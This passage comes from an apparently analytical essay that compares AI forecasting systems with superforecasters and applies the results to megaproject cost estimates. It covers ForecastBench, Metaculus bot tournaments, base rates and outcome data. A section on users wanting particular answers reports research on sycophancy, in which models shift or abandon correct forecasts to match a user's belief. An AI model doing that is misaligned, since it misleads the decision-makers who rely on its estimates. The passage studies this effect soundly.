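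An operator can correct these forecasts with the method governments use for railways. It is much easier here because every finished task adds an outcome within minutes or hours. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would remove the average bias, but the typical error would still be a factor of about 2.6, down from 3.8, if the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve. The same kind of correction would reduce Astra's typical error only from a factor of 2.9 to about 2.8.

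### Accuracy against skilled human forecasters

Researchers have much more evidence on questions about world events. The best human benchmark is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The best models scored better than the site's ordinary users but clearly worse than superforecasters.

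ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows language models closing the gap with superforecasters. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top one, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

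The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for differences between the old questions and the new ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline that has not been updated since 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

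Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and machines answer the same new questions. Developers' automated forecasters, or bots, compete for $175,000 in prizes a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). In the spring 2026 season, ten professional forecasters (Pros) answered 99 of the bots' questions, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then formed a team of the ten best bots, judged by their results on other questions, so that no bot could join the team through luck on the 99 shared questions.

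On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means they were equally accurate. For each score, the last column shows the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 80 per cent.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent to the Pros' 80% |
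|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

Wilson (2026) reported the summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. A difference that small is well within chance (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked everyone individually, Pros took the top four places, so the best people still did better than the best single bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding forecasters did not help when most of them were worse.

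The comparison also depends on what information forecasters receive with each question. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the current market price, which they could simply copy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the price. None had demonstrably beaten it after allowing for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The price is the baseline here, as the planners' estimate plus a standard uplift is for a railway. An AI system that matches skilled forecasters is an achievement, but a decision-maker who already has a good market price may gain little from either.

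### Base rates without a prompt

A forecaster takes the outside view by starting from a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar past cases. Developers often explicitly tell models to do this. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) and *AlphaBet* (2026) both instruct their agents to "set the outside view first" and anchor the initial estimate there. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for the historical frequency of similar events before the details of the case.

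Instructions to estimate base rates may not be necessary. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its spring tournament, bots that explicitly estimated base rates did no better than the rest (the correlation with score was 0.02). With only 41 bots, though, the data are also consistent with a true correlation of about 0.3 in either direction. We also can't tell from the survey why there was no clear benefit. The better models may already use base rates without a separate step, or the makers of weaker bots may have been more likely to add one.

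There is some evidence that models used base rates badly in 2025. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites Nel's study of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which leading models were overconfident and mostly did worse than the base rate. Nesvold and Bratvold's oil-field models failed in the same way. Current systems are much stronger, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks they are especially well suited to finding data and establishing base rates.

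The time estimates suggest that models can also apply a base rate that doesn't fit the case. Without being told to take the outside view, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed an hour and a half, which looks like a base rate, for programs that took between 5 minutes and 3 hours. The guess suited one model and was far too long for the other. The equivalent for a megaproject would be to add the 40 per cent by which railways overrun to an estimate that already includes a generous reserve. A useful test would therefore check which reference class a model chose, as well as whether it mentioned one.

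### When the user wants a particular answer

A decision tree gives the same forecast whoever runs it, but a language model may change its answer to suit the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research by Fanous and colleagues on medical and mathematical questions, in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of cases and switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 per cent. Atwell and colleagues found that models move further towards a user's belief than rational updating would justify.

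Most of these questions were not about forecasting. Forecasts could be more vulnerable because nobody can yet look up the right answer, or less vulnerable if the model has strong evidence from similar cases. The size of the effect on project estimates is still unknown.

*BASIL* (2025) has a design that could measure it. The researchers ask a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's belief, and with the same belief attributed to the user. They measure each shift in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability.

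Suppose a model gives a railway a 50 per cent chance of opening on time. The figure rises to 60 per cent if the prompt says that a third party expects it to open on time, and to 70 per cent if the prompt says that the user does. The log odds are 0, 0.41 and 0.85. The rise to 60 per cent may be a reasonable response to another person's judgement. The further rise to 70 per cent is harder to justify unless the user knows more than the third party. A project's planners often do know more, but they also have more reason to hope that it will open on time.

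A draft estimate can influence the forecast even if the user expresses no preference. Suppose a model would forecast a cost of 1.4 billion from the facts of a railway, and the planners' draft estimate is 1.0 billion. Weighting the two equally gives 1.2 billion, which would be sensible if drafts were right on average. But if similar projects have overrun their drafts by 40 per cent, correcting this draft for that overrun also gives 1.4 billion, so the forecast should not change.

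Most forecasters on ForecastBench would have done better to stay close to the market prices they received, but staying close to a sponsor's estimate would be a mistake. To use either figure well, a model needs information about who produced it and how accurate such figures have been.

Small changes in wording can also affect forecasts. In 4,100 sessions with Fable 5 and Sol, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that replacing "complete" with "finish" or the reverse changed the average time estimate by 7 to 11 per cent. A sponsor could try many wordings and keep the lowest answer, without asking the model to be optimistic. To prevent this, a funder could fix the wording in advance. It could also obtain one forecast from the checkable facts alone, then another in a new session that includes the sponsor's estimate. The difference between the two would show how much the sponsor's estimate had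 changed the forecast.

### Outcome data and stronger models

In the megaproject studies, good records of outcomes often mattered more than a complex model, as the simple reference forecast for Norwegian oil showed.

*BRIDGE* offers partial support from a very different field. Liu and colleagues estimated each task's difficulty from which AI models had solved it, then used 170 tasks with known human completion times to convert difficulty into the time a person would need. Each extra point of difficulty multiplied that time by about 2.26. For 92.3 per cent of the Cybench problems, the method's estimate was between half and double the recorded time. It did better than two language models that were given only task descriptions and a few examples.

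But outcome data alone were not enough. A simpler formula that used only each task's success rate badly underestimated the times because it did not account for some tasks having been attempted by stronger models than others. The comparison also favours *BRIDGE*, which needs many attempts at the task whose duration it estimates. A railway is built only once, so those repeated attempts would not be available.

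Stronger models have an advantage on general forecasting questions. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the version with more reasoning did better in every pair. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with high reasoning effort and 4.6 without it. By contrast, eleven bots that used one older model with different search methods had scores similar to one another.

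The two findings are compatible. A model trained only on 71 oil fields has to learn every relationship from those fields. A language model has already learned about companies, elections and prices from a vast amount of text, and more reasoning can help it apply that knowledge. But it can't work out by reasoning how far one ministry's early estimates usually fall short if nobody has published the original budgets. A funder choosing between a better model and a better archive of past estimates would probably gain more from the archive, at least for project costs.

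### From a tournament to a decision

A model in a live tournament can't have learned the answers beforehand, as it might have in a backtest, because nobody knows them yet. But live tournaments don't solve the problem that arises when people adapt their behaviour to a forecast. One question in the spring tournament was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Unlike a railway sponsor seeking approval, Tesla had no reason to change its deliveries, or the figures available to the bots, in response to a bot's prediction.

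Unlike a simple uplift, a language model can compare a sponsor's claims with contract prices, audits and reports on earlier projects. But if most of the documents come from the sponsor, even an impartial reading of them can produce a forecast that is too optimistic. High accuracy on questions with independent news coverage doesn't show how well a model would detect costs that a business case left out.

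Decisions also require conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular action. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) considers AI at least as good as top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. For example, a funder choosing among ten river crossings needs to know what each would cost if built. Records cover only the projects that governments chose, so a model could predict the costs of those projects accurately and still be wrong about the rejected alternatives.

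### Where the analogy breaks

Many useful forecasts have little in common with those for megaprojects. If a shop uses a model to forecast next week's umbrella sales, it learns the actual figure within days, and nobody gains from falsifying it. A few months of forecasts would reveal any bias. The external reviews and sealed models that might suit a railway would cost the shop more than the errors they prevented.

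Tournament questions also limit how much a single extreme outcome can lower a bot's score. More than half of the questions in the spring tournament had yes-or-no answers. For numerical questions, Metaculus rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within a stated range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst answers. Megaproject budgets have no such protection. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about quantiles in autumn 2026, which would more closely resemble forecasting a P80 or P90 budget.

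The lessons from megaprojects apply best to other forecasts whose outcomes take years to appear and whose data come from people with a stake in the result. A company may ask a model whether its new product will be profitable in ten years, and supply all the market research. A ministry may announce the savings from a computer system and then ask a model to estimate them. These projects may cost far less than a billion dollars, but their forecasts can have the same weaknesses: few comparable outcomes, figures from people who want approval, and a user who has already chosen an answer.
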